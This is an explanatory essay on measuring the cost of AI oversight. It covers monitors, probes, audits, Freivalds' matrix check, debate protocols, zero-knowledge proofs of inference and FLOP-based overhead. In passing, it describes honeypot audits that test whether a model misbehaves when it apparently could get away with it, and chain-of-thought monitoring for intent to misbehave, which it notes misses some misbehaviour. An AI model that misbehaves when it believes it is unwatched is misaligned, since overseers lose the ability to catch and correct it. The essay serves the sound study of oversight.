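# Measuring the Cost of AI Oversight and Choosing Fair Baselines

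## What oversight costs and what a claim of cheapness says

AI oversight is any monitoring, auditing or verification meant to find out whether an AI system behaves as it should. Examples include a company screening chatbot conversations for requests to help build weapons, a government institute testing a model before release, and a programmer running a test suite on code that a model wrote. Each of these takes computation, waiting time, money or people's working hours. Developers take this into account when they decide how much oversight to run, so the inventors of a new method have good reason to call it cheap, and they often do, though they mean quite different things by the word.

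### What a language model does when it answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model contains a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, and training adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*. These strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. People usually give a model's size as its parameter count. The "8B" in the name of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, stands for 8 billion parameters.

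A forward pass is one trip of data through all the model's layers. To answer a question, the model first runs one pass over the whole question, called the prefill, and produces the first token of its answer. It then runs another pass for each later token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes, while reading a 500-token question can take just one. That one pass still does arithmetic for every token in the question, so reading takes much less time than writing, but the saving in computation is much smaller.

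As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations are the closest thing we have to a view of the model at work. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), the probe for Qwen3-8B is a single list of 4,096 numbers. The computer multiplies each number by the matching activation and adds the products to get a score.

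Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without written reasoning answers "sugar cube". A reasoning system tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. Reaching the better answer takes more tokens, and so more forward passes. An overseer can also read the extra text, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends checking it for signs of an intent to misbehave. The paper acknowledges that this method, like every other known oversight method, misses some misbehaviour.

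### Monitoring, auditing and verification

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that studies advanced models. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* sorts oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident.

Monitoring examines a system's behaviour while people are using it, so its cost recurs with every request. For example, a small language model (the monitor) might read every request to a chatbot (the protected model) and give it a danger score, with any request above a threshold going to a human reviewer.

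An audit is a bounded examination. Before a release, testers might put the model in a staged situation where it could misbehave and apparently get away with it (a "honeypot") and record what it does over a thousand runs. The spending stops when the testing stops, however many people later use the model. An investigation after an incident is also bounded, so for cost purposes it counts as an audit.

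Verification checks one particular result. If a model answers that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a checker can test the answer with a single multiplication, without knowing how the model found the factors. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full UK AISI study, defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. Checking arithmetic is a borderline case under that definition, but a wrong result is a kind of undesired behaviour, and the cost of catching it raises the same accounting questions.

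The audit is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once. The monitor's work on one more request is a marginal cost. Most methods have both kinds of cost, since somebody has to build and test a monitor before it can score anything.

### Overhead

Overhead is the extra cost of oversight as a fraction of some reference cost, usually the cost of running the protected model:

overhead = extra cost of oversight ÷ reference cost

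If a company spends $10,000 on computing for a day of answers and monitoring adds $300, the overhead is 3%. The $10,000 deserves as much scrutiny as the $300, though most readers will focus on the $300.

*Representation Transitions* is a good example because it states its denominator explicitly. The paper concerns agents, which are models that plan and use tools over many steps. At each step the monitor re-reads the conversation so far in one forward pass, and the paper compares the time this takes with the time the agent's own step takes. Agents' steps vary in length, so the paper fixes the step at 256 generated tokens to keep the denominator stable across models. That choice is sensible, but the overhead figure depends on it. With the same monitor, an agent that writes 512 tokens per step would show roughly half the overhead of one that writes 256, and an agent that writes 64 would show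 about four times as much as at 256.

### One monitor, three truthful claims

In an invented chatbot service, the protected model needs 100 units of computation to answer a typical request. The service used to screen requests with a large monitor that took 25 units per request, and it now uses a small one that takes 1. The protected model can't start until the small monitor has read the request, which takes 0.3 seconds. The first word of an answer therefore appears after 0.6 seconds, instead of the 0.3 seconds it would take without any monitor.

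The company can now say three things about its monitor, all of them true.

| Claim | What goes into the count | Unit | Amount of work | Baseline | Quality of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1% overhead" | The monitor's arithmetic | Computation | One whole request | The protected model alone | Not stated |
| "25 times cheaper" | The monitor's arithmetic | Computation | One whole request | The old monitor | Not stated |
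| "A doubling of delay" | The user's wait | Seconds | The first word of one answer | The service with no monitor | Not stated |

If the full answer takes 15 seconds to write out, the same 0.3 seconds makes it only 2% slower. A press release would probably emphasize that the new monitor uses 25 times less computation than the old one, but the service's total computation has fallen by only about 19%, from 125 units to 101.

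Any claim that oversight is cheap has five parts, shown in the last five columns of the table. A reader who is missing one of them doesn't know what the claim means.

**What goes into the count.** The single unit in the example covers only the monitor's own computation. Suppose the service handles a million requests a day and the monitor flags one in a hundred. Human reviewers then receive 10,000 requests a day, and at two minutes each they need about 333 hours to check them. The 1% figure is still correct, but it doesn't include this work. Published figures can be just as narrow. *MCAIR* (2026), which uses a probe to monitor agents, reports a time of under 0.2 milliseconds per model call for the scoring step alone. The paper states that this excludes running the model, attaching the software that captures the activations, moving them from the GPU to the CPU, and any correction that follows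 an alarm. It reports the correction runs separately because correction changes the agent's path, so the overhead per call isn't fixed.

The resources used for oversight can be measured in computation, seconds, working hours or money, and these need not rise or fall together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prices a language-model monitor by the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, each at its own rate. These rates differ roughly tenfold between model tiers. Two monitors that process the same number of tokens can therefore differ about tenfold in price, which a token count alone does not reflect.

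The same benchmark measures cost per trace, which is the complete record of a conversation or an agent's run. Cost per message is a worse measure because it can depend on the length of the trace. If each message is 100 tokens, a monitor that reads each message once reads 1,000 tokens over a 10-message trace. A monitor that rereads the whole trace whenever a new message arrives reads 100, then 200, then 300 and so on, for a total of 5,500. For 20 messages, the totals are 2,000 and 21,000. The number of tokens the second monitor reads grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, so its cost per message in short test chats would be far too low an estimate for long ones.

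A claim that oversight is "cheaper" needs a baseline, which could be, for example, no oversight, an older monitor or a deliberately expensive one. The choice of baseline can affect the comparison more than any other factor. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), the same monitor, even in its best case, uses between 4 and 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, depending on the agent, and about a billion times as much as a simple readout of the agent's activations.

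A monitor that never flags anything is very cheap, so a cost comparison should also report the catch rate (the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Suppose the old monitor in the example caught 95 of every 100 harmful requests and the new one catches 80, with equal false alarms. The new monitor is then "25 times cheaper" but also worse. How much quality is lost with a cheaper monitor depends on the job, so a good result on one job may not hold on another. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests monitors that follow a trace step by step and scores them by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than chance). Where users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, these monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter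 model. Where the harmful instructions came in through injected text, the better of two versions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one.

### The alignment tax

Costs of this kind are part of what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost of a safe AI system over the unsafe alternative. An "aligned" system is, roughly, one that tries to do what its operators want. *Alignment Tax*, the reference entry on the forum LessWrong, counts developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the maximum tax, where making the system safe destroys all its usefulness.

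The term goes back to Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback. He used it while mapping the field in a talk at the 2019 Effective Altruism Global conference. *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) shared the talk and its slides, and the talk appeared online the next year as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). In a comment on the 2019 post, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". Christiano saw two ways to deal with it, which were to persuade companies and governments to accept the tax or to do research that reduces it. It is less clear whether the underlying idea was his. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, an essay from 2022, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits Christiano with popularizing the term.

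Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. Leike's examples come from OpenAI's models. His rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. The alignment steps for GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, the team could do them in three. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division into performance, cost and date, and rates one proposal for safe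 AI well on the first two and poorly on the third.

Oversight can incur all three of Leike's taxes. Building a monitor incurs a development tax. An audit before release also takes effort, and it may delay the launch. False alarms that block legitimate requests make the product worse, which is a performance tax. Leike counts the restrictive safety filters on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example.

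Leike proposes that if an aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance, its performance tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100%. His next example is a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, and he puts its tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. By the rule of the first example it should be 30%, because the unaligned model would also have produced one of the four answers. The 40% is right only if the four answers come on top of an ordinary first attempt. This is a small slip in an informal post, but it shows how easily total computation can be counted in a figure that should include only the extra.

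The definition of the tax already includes a baseline, because "extra" means extra relative to the unaligned alternative. By that standard, the monitor in the invented example costs 1%. "25 times cheaper" doesn't measure the tax, because the old monitor was itself part of the tax. A stated baseline still leaves room for different numbers. In another of Leike's examples, AI systems do the alignment research for a new model, and without any tax their computation would come to 1% of the new model's development cost. A tax of 1,000% on that work would bring the total to only 11% of the development cost. But he thinks a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because its customers can easily switch to a competitor.

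Even the sign of the tax can depend on the measure. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, so the tax was positive there. But human raters on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which makes the tax negative by Leike's reckoning.

*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* argues that nobody knows the true tax until all the mistakes have come to light, and perhaps not even then. Suppose an unsafe system works 99% of the time and fails badly in the other 1%. If the failure never happens, the money spent on precautions looks wasted, though it may have been well spent. A comparison that leaves out the expected cost of the unsafe system's failures makes that system look cheaper than it is.

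## Operation counts: when checking takes fewer steps than doing

Computer scientists can estimate how much work a method takes without running it by counting its steps and working out how that count grows with the size of the problem, usually written n. A method that takes O(n²) steps needs at most some constant times n² steps once n is large, so doubling n can roughly quadruple the work. The notation leaves out the constant, so 3n² and 3,000n² are both O(n²).

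Checking often takes far fewer operations than doing. Factoring a 40-digit number by trying divisors one by one may take 10²⁰ divisions. Checking a proposed pair of 20-digit factors means multiplying them, which takes about 400 single-digit multiplications by the school method. Better factoring methods shrink this gap but leave it very large. The checker needs so few steps because someone else has already found the answer, and the count usually leaves out the work of finding it. A checker can also save steps by testing at random and accepting a small chance of error.

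### Freivalds' algorithm

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, makes up most of the arithmetic in running and training language models. Suppose a cloud company multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a result C. Each entry of the product takes n multiplications and about n additions, and the product has n² entries, so the ordinary method takes about 2n³ operations.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check in 1977. Gasieniec and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, credit it with pioneering the study of certifying algorithms, where checking an answer should cost substantially less than computing it again. The check has four steps:

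1. Pick a random column of n numbers, r, in which each number is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two columns match.

Because of the brackets in A(Br), the checker only multiplies a matrix by a column. It does this three times, and each multiplication takes about 2n² operations, for a total of about 6n².

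For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A(Br) and (22, 51) from Cr, and rejects. With r = (1, 0), it gets (19, 43) from both and accepts the wrong product. The checker catches the error with two of the four possible columns.

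A wrong product passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With every other number in r fixed, row i of the difference multiplied by r is zero for at most one of the two values that the j-th number can take. A wrong product therefore passes k independent checks with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million for twenty checks. A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic, so the false-alarm rate is zero. The company mustn't know r before it commits to C, or it could choose a wrong answer that passes.

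For n = 8,192, multiplying takes about 1.1 trillion operations and one check takes about 400 million, which is fewer by a factor of n/3, or about 2,700. With twenty checks, the factor falls to about 137.

### From operations to milliseconds

A chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. NVIDIA lists its H100, a widely used AI chip, at 3.35 trillion bytes per second for reading memory and 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The second figure applies to matrices with zeros in a particular pattern, which the chip can skip. For ordinary matrices the peak is half that, about 989 trillion. Each 8,192 × 8,192 matrix takes up 134 million bytes at 16 bits per number, and both jobs involve three matrices.

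| | Multiplying | One check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 trillion | 403 million | 2,731 |
| Arithmetic at peak rate | 1.11 ms | 0.0004 ms | 2,731 |
| Moving three matrices | 0.12 ms | 0.12 ms | 1 |
| Ideal time (the longer of the two) | 1.11 ms | 0.12 ms | 9.2 |

Checking is about nine times as fast as doing the computation, though it would be less than five times as fast using the starred figure. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and the check needs only one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly the whole check. The speed of reading memory also often limits how fast language models run.

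The time saving still grows in proportion to n, but it is much smaller, about n/886 instead of n/3. For matrices smaller than about 886 × 886, memory access also takes up all of the ideal multiplication's time, and checking saves no time.

Repetition shows the opposite effect, since twenty checks take twenty times as many operations as one but about the same ideal time. A checker can put twenty random columns side by side and multiply by all of them at once, so it reads each large matrix only once. The arithmetic then takes about 0.008 ms, which still fits within the 0.12 ms of reading. Real programs fall short of both peak rates, so these times are lower limits.

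Rounding causes a different problem. Chips store most numbers approximately, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the format allows. *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency…"* (2016) found this flaw in a published scheme for checking matrix products from an untrusted cloud. The scheme tests for exact equality, which works in finite fields, where arithmetic is exact, but not with rounded numbers. With rounded numbers, the checker has to allow some tolerance and can miss errors smaller than that.

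The size of the errors that the check can miss depends on the number format. Suppose the entries of C are near 100 and stored in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Near 100, BF16 values are 0.5 apart, so each entry is off by about 0.14 on average. Multiplying by a random r adds up about 4,096 entries per row, and their rounding errors typically combine to about 9. Over 8,192 rows, the largest combined error will be about 40. A checker who wants few false alarms must therefore accept differences of up to 40, so a single entry of 120 that should be 100 will go unnoticed however often the check runs.

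*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) draws r from a normal distribution instead of from zeros and ones. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product would then almost never pass a single check. With rounding, the chance of missing an error over k checks falls as pᵏ, where p depends on the fault and on the precision of the arithmetic. The 2⁻ᵏ bound for zeros and ones covers every possible error only in exact arithmetic.

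### Debate: few steps for the judge

Unlike a matrix product, which has an exact definition, the soundness of every clause in a contract is a matter of human judgement, and people's time is expensive. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked out how many steps each party needs.

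The task is modelled as a procedure of T steps, some of which require a human judgement. In the simplest protocol, debater A carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Debater B then names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest B can point to an error if A made one, and if A made none, any step B names will pass the check.

The judge's own work grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of steps in the procedure, multiplied by the length of one question. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the procedure is. But each debater may need O(T log T) steps, somewhat more than the procedure itself, so a debate uses at least about twice the computation of doing the task. "Doubly-efficient" means that the debaters' work stays polynomial in the problem size, an advance on the 2018 version, where it could be exponential.

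During training, real raters answer the judge's questions. Once the models are in use, no person judges the answers, and the operator trusts A's answer unless B objects. The saving in human time therefore comes only during training and does not grow with use, while B's computation is needed for every new question.

The theorem holds only under strong conditions. The task must have a written record that a person could in principle check from start to finish. Both debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. The simple protocol also requires that the same question always get the same human judgement.

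A second theorem allows raters to disagree, and there the constant becomes important. It depends on K, which measures how far the final result can shift when the raters' probabilities shift a little. In the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192 × (150K)² × log 100 ratings of it. With K = 1, that is about 20 million ratings of one step. For a fixed K, this number doesn't depend on T, and a tighter proof might shrink it a great deal. But K can be as large as T, and then the count grows with T², which is worse than asking people about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the method reduces the number of ratings only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

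Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the judge's reading more precisely, in bits. They describe the task as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of s gates, and then three more bits for that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits in total.

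The paper's headline example, about 20 queries for a million-bit input "regardless of the computational complexity", is slightly overstated. Twenty is the minimum for any problem that depends on all million bits, and the upper bound for a circuit of a trillion gates is 43. Both numbers are tiny, but the measure doesn't count the trillion values Alice has to write out in the second case. The measure also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would scale this way. Reading a bit is also not much like making a human judgement, since a rater may have to read pages of context to answer one yes-or-no question.

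The judge in a debate checks only a few steps, so debate also fails if the honest side can't find the flawed one. This is known to happen with *obfuscated arguments*, where a debater splits a question into many smaller ones and answers one of them wrongly, but neither debater can feasibly work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to reduce the problem by having the second debater give probabilities for the smaller answers.

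Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to relying on two equally able models, one of them truthful, and use a single model instead. Their method works if the task is robust, meaning the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The judge can then spot-check the answers, and in their best protocol the number of human judgements grows with 1/ε. The checks are a random sample, so if more than 1% of the answers are false, 300 checks will find at least one false answer about 95% of the time. Another protocol needs only one query but requires the source of the answers to have a special algebraic structure.

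No single-model protocol can do this for every task, because when the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Contracts may well be such a case. Both Chen and colleagues and the 2023 debate paper use a long contract as their motivating example, and the debate paper cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

### Proofs of inference: little work for the checker, much for the prover

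A customer who sends a question to an AI company normally can't tell which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced the answer without revealing the model's weights, but the proof doesn't show that the answer is true or harmless.

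The company, here the prover, turns the model's calculation into equations over whole numbers. It then publishes a short fingerprint of the numbers, so that it can't change them later, and answers random challenges about them. One common technique, the sumcheck protocol, reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. As in Freivalds' algorithm, a cheating prover would have to guess the challenges in advance. The checker handles one short message per round, while the prover has to work through all billion terms.

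*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why generating a proof is so much slower than running the model. AI chips are built for 8- and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the GPU memory allocated for these values totals about 2.9 trillion bytes, and the work fits on one GPU only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

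Developers of proof systems often report speedups over earlier ones. *zkGPT* proves a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, which is 279 and 185 times faster than two earlier systems. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) takes 14 seconds for a model with 250,000 parameters and reports a 17× speedup over a system called ezkl, but the 237 seconds it uses for ezkl come from ezkl's own published benchmark, not from a run on the same laptop. These are real advances in cryptography, but a customer or regulator who wants to know the overhead needs a comparison with the computation required to run the model without a proof.

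*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that its proof system is 40 to 64 times as fast per parameter and token as zkLLM, a system from 2024, but takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. The proof covers a whole-number version of the model, which picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

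Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, has an overhead of 70–95 times. That multiple is higher than Sable's, but by Solberg's own comparison, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on an ordinary model, per token and per parameter in use. On a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, Sable takes 6 to 11 times longer than FlashProve. A multiple can be low because the proof is fast or because the ordinary run it is compared with is slow, and Sable's proof is compared with a run on its own engine for the whole-number model.

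FlashProve and Sable proofs also cover different amounts of work. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on an H100, so proving a 1,024-token window takes about 9 seconds of GPU time. By default, that proof checks only the one token after the window, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply.

Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM as 249 to 341 times slower than ordinary software on the same machine, but the true slowdown is probably larger. The 249 figure is based on the 47.8 seconds zkLLM took to prove one of the model's 32 layers on a 2,048-token input, which implies that the ordinary run took 0.19 seconds. One layer needs roughly 0.9 trillion operations, which would take about 3 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so 0.19 seconds looks more like the time for all 32 layers. If it is, the slowdown for the whole model is closer to 8,000 times.

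Estimates can also overstate how long proving takes. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate multiplies the 986 seconds for a commitment and the 803 seconds for a proof by 2,000. But the commitment is a fingerprint of the fixed weights, which the company can compute once and reuse, and the 803 seconds already covers a pass over 2,048 tokens. A system that proved the finished text in one such pass would need about a quarter of an hour.

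Checking is usually quick, though not always quick compared with doing the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method cuts the check to 12 milliseconds by opening only the values along a path through the network, which gives weaker evidence than a proof of the whole run. Sable's check of the 4,096-token proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, while the GPU took about 2 seconds to compute the tokens. The core is far cheaper than the GPU, so the check may still cost less than the computation.

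VeriLoRA, which proves that fine-tuning steps were done correctly, is a more extreme case. Xia and colleagues measured about 40 seconds to check a step that took 253 seconds to prove. Its developers say proving takes about a thousand times as long as running the step without a proof. By that ratio, the step alone would take about a quarter of a second, and checking it would take about 160 times as long. Checking therefore saves no time, but it gives the checker assurance without access to the private weights and data.

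### Growth, constants and who pays

A step count shows how work grows with problem size. Freivalds' check gets faster relative to multiplication as matrices grow, regardless of hardware or engineering. But the growth a step count predicts may not show at the sizes people use. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), making GPT-2's input eight times longer multiplied proving time by only about 1.8. One reason is that fixed work can hide the growth until the part that depends on input length outgrows it. In VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues found that the work on fixed weights stayed at about 11.5 seconds as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens.

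Constant factors can make a ranking by growth rate useless in practice. Gasieniec and colleagues give O(n^2.373) as the best known growth rate for matrix multiplication in 2016, well below n³. Against that baseline, the advantage of Freivalds' check grows only as about n^0.37. But the methods with the lowest growth rates have such large constants that nobody uses them on matrices of practical size, so 2n³ remains the fairer baseline for a real chip.

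A method can take the same number of operations on two cards but run on only one of them, because the other has too little memory. Xia and colleagues found that one fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 GB of memory. It finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card but couldn't run on a 40 GB card of the same design.

Finally, someone has to do the computation that the checker avoids. If proving takes 45 times as much computation as running the model, rerunning the model for one suspicious customer is more efficient than producing a proof. If a thousand customers would each want their own rerun of the same result, one proof that all of them can check may take less computation in total. The company would then do nearly all of the computation and would presumably pass the cost on in its prices.

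## FLOPs: estimating the computation a monitor uses

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Anyone who knows a language model's size and the length of a text can estimate how many FLOPs the model would use to process the text without having to run it, so papers on monitors often report computation in FLOPs.

### The 2N rule

Nearly all of a model's parameters are in matrices. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, explains that this makes two operations per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOPs per token. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion FLOPs to read or write one token.

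The usual reference for the rule is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Its N excludes the embedding table, where the model only looks up each token. But the last step of writing, which scores every token in the vocabulary, takes 2 × vocabulary size × width FLOPs according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), where width is the number of activations a layer produces per token. A monitor that returns one score per text can skip most of this step.

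The rule also drops part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Comparing a token with its predecessors uses no parameters, so N doesn't reflect it, and the work grows with the length of the text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) includes it:

FLOPs for one token = 2N + 4 × layers × attention width × number of tokens in the context

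Over a whole text, the average token has half the text before it, so the 4 becomes a 2. In the standard design, attention then increases the 2N by a fraction equal to text length ÷ (12 × width). Kaplan and colleagues call this extra computation "relatively small" whenever the fraction is below 1, but a fraction just below 1 nearly doubles the total. The extra computation made little difference for their own texts, which were 1,024 tokens long.

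The attention term matters more for small monitors, because they are narrow. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give both the 2N term and the attention term for several models in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. On a 4,000-token text, attention adds about 4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 13% for Llama-3.2-1B. At 100,000 tokens, it adds 94% and 328%. A 1B monitor that reads everything the 70B model processes would have an overhead of 1.4% by the 2N rule, but about 3.2% at 100,000 tokens once attention is included. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies small models, keeps the attention term for this reason. Model design also matters. In Gemma-3-27B, only one layer in six attends to the whole text, and attention adds about 20% at 100,000 tokens.

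### The overhead of a separate monitor

For texts of ordinary length, the 2N rule gives a simple formula. The 2 cancels out:

overhead = share of traffic monitored × (monitor's active parameters × tokens it reads and writes) ÷ (protected model's active parameters × tokens it reads and writes)

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In many models that means all of them.

Suppose a 70B model reads a 1,000-token question and writes a 500-token answer. A 4B monitor reads the whole exchange plus 290 tokens of instructions, then writes a 10-token verdict, processing 1,800 tokens in total. The overhead is (4 × 1,800) ÷ (70 × 1,500), or 6.9%. If the monitor checks one exchange in ten, the overhead falls to 0.7%. A monitor as large as the protected model would have an overhead of 120%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) similarly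 warns that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, each prompted monitor run on local machines scores a text five times, and the benchmark averages the scores. Its FLOPs formula multiplies only the output tokens by five, because a monitor can read the text once and then generate all five answers.

### Re-reading and caching

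A monitor needs a cache to answer repeatedly after reading a transcript only once. This cache, called the KV cache, stores intermediate results as the model reads, so that later tokens can use them for attention. If the model has already read 1,900 tokens of a transcript, it needs to process only the next 100.

In the earlier example of a trace with twenty 100-token messages, a monitor processes 2,000 tokens if it reads each message once and 21,000 if it rereads the trace from the start at every message. With a 4B monitor and a 70B agent that caches its own context, the overhead is 5.7% in the first case and 60% in the second. But if the agent also reprocesses the trace at every message, it processes 21,000 tokens, and the overhead drops back to 5.7%. The agent's repeated computation hides the monitor's, so a fair report of overhead has to include what both of them cache.

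A cache only helps while the beginning of the text stays the same, so a monitor that reads a new summary at every step has to process its input from the start each time. Caching also doesn't remove the attention work, since each new token still has to be compared with all the earlier ones.

Short checks can use a lot of computation when repeated, even if the text being checked is cached. The method in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping* repeatedly interrupts a model's reasoning and makes it give an answer of at most 24 tokens. With the earlier reasoning cached, these checks use 43–83% as many FLOPs as the original reasoning. Counting tokens gives 45–85%, so the more careful FLOP count makes little difference here.

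An operator could also ask the protected model itself the monitoring question, at the end of the conversation it has just processed. By the 2N rule, a 70B model that reads a 50-token question and writes one token needs about 7 trillion FLOPs. An 8B monitor reading a 1,500-token conversation from the beginning needs 24 trillion, so the 70B model would use less computation despite being much larger. McKenzie and colleagues mention this possibility but say it is unclear how it would affect accuracy.

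### Probes and the activations they reuse

The simplest probe needs two FLOPs per activation, one multiplication and one addition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes Gemma 3 27B as an example and assumes it has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads every layer then needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A forward pass through a separate model, Gemma 3 4B, needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, which is about 21,000 times as many.

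The dimensions in this example appear to be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe uses about 667,000 FLOPs and the ratio falls to 12,000. The conclusion still holds by a wide margin. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion FLOPs per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.001% to that and the 4B monitor adds roughly 15%.

These estimates leave out the computation that produces the activations, which is reasonable only if the protected model is running anyway and the overseer can access them. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested probes both when these conditions held and when they didn't. In the first test, the probes read activations from Qwen2.5-32B as it produced its own answers. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, needed about 760,000 times as many extra FLOPs as the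 best all-round probe, but it was somewhat more accurate, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.971.

In the second test, smaller models wrote the answers, and the researchers ran the text through Qwen2.5-32B only to obtain activations for the probes. That pass takes 64 billion FLOPs per token, eight times as many as Qwen3Guard uses and 21 times as many as the smallest protected model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The probe was also less accurate than Qwen3Guard, with an AUC of 0.962 against 0.978 on the 1.5B model's answers and 0.887 against 0.916 on those of a 4B reasoning model.

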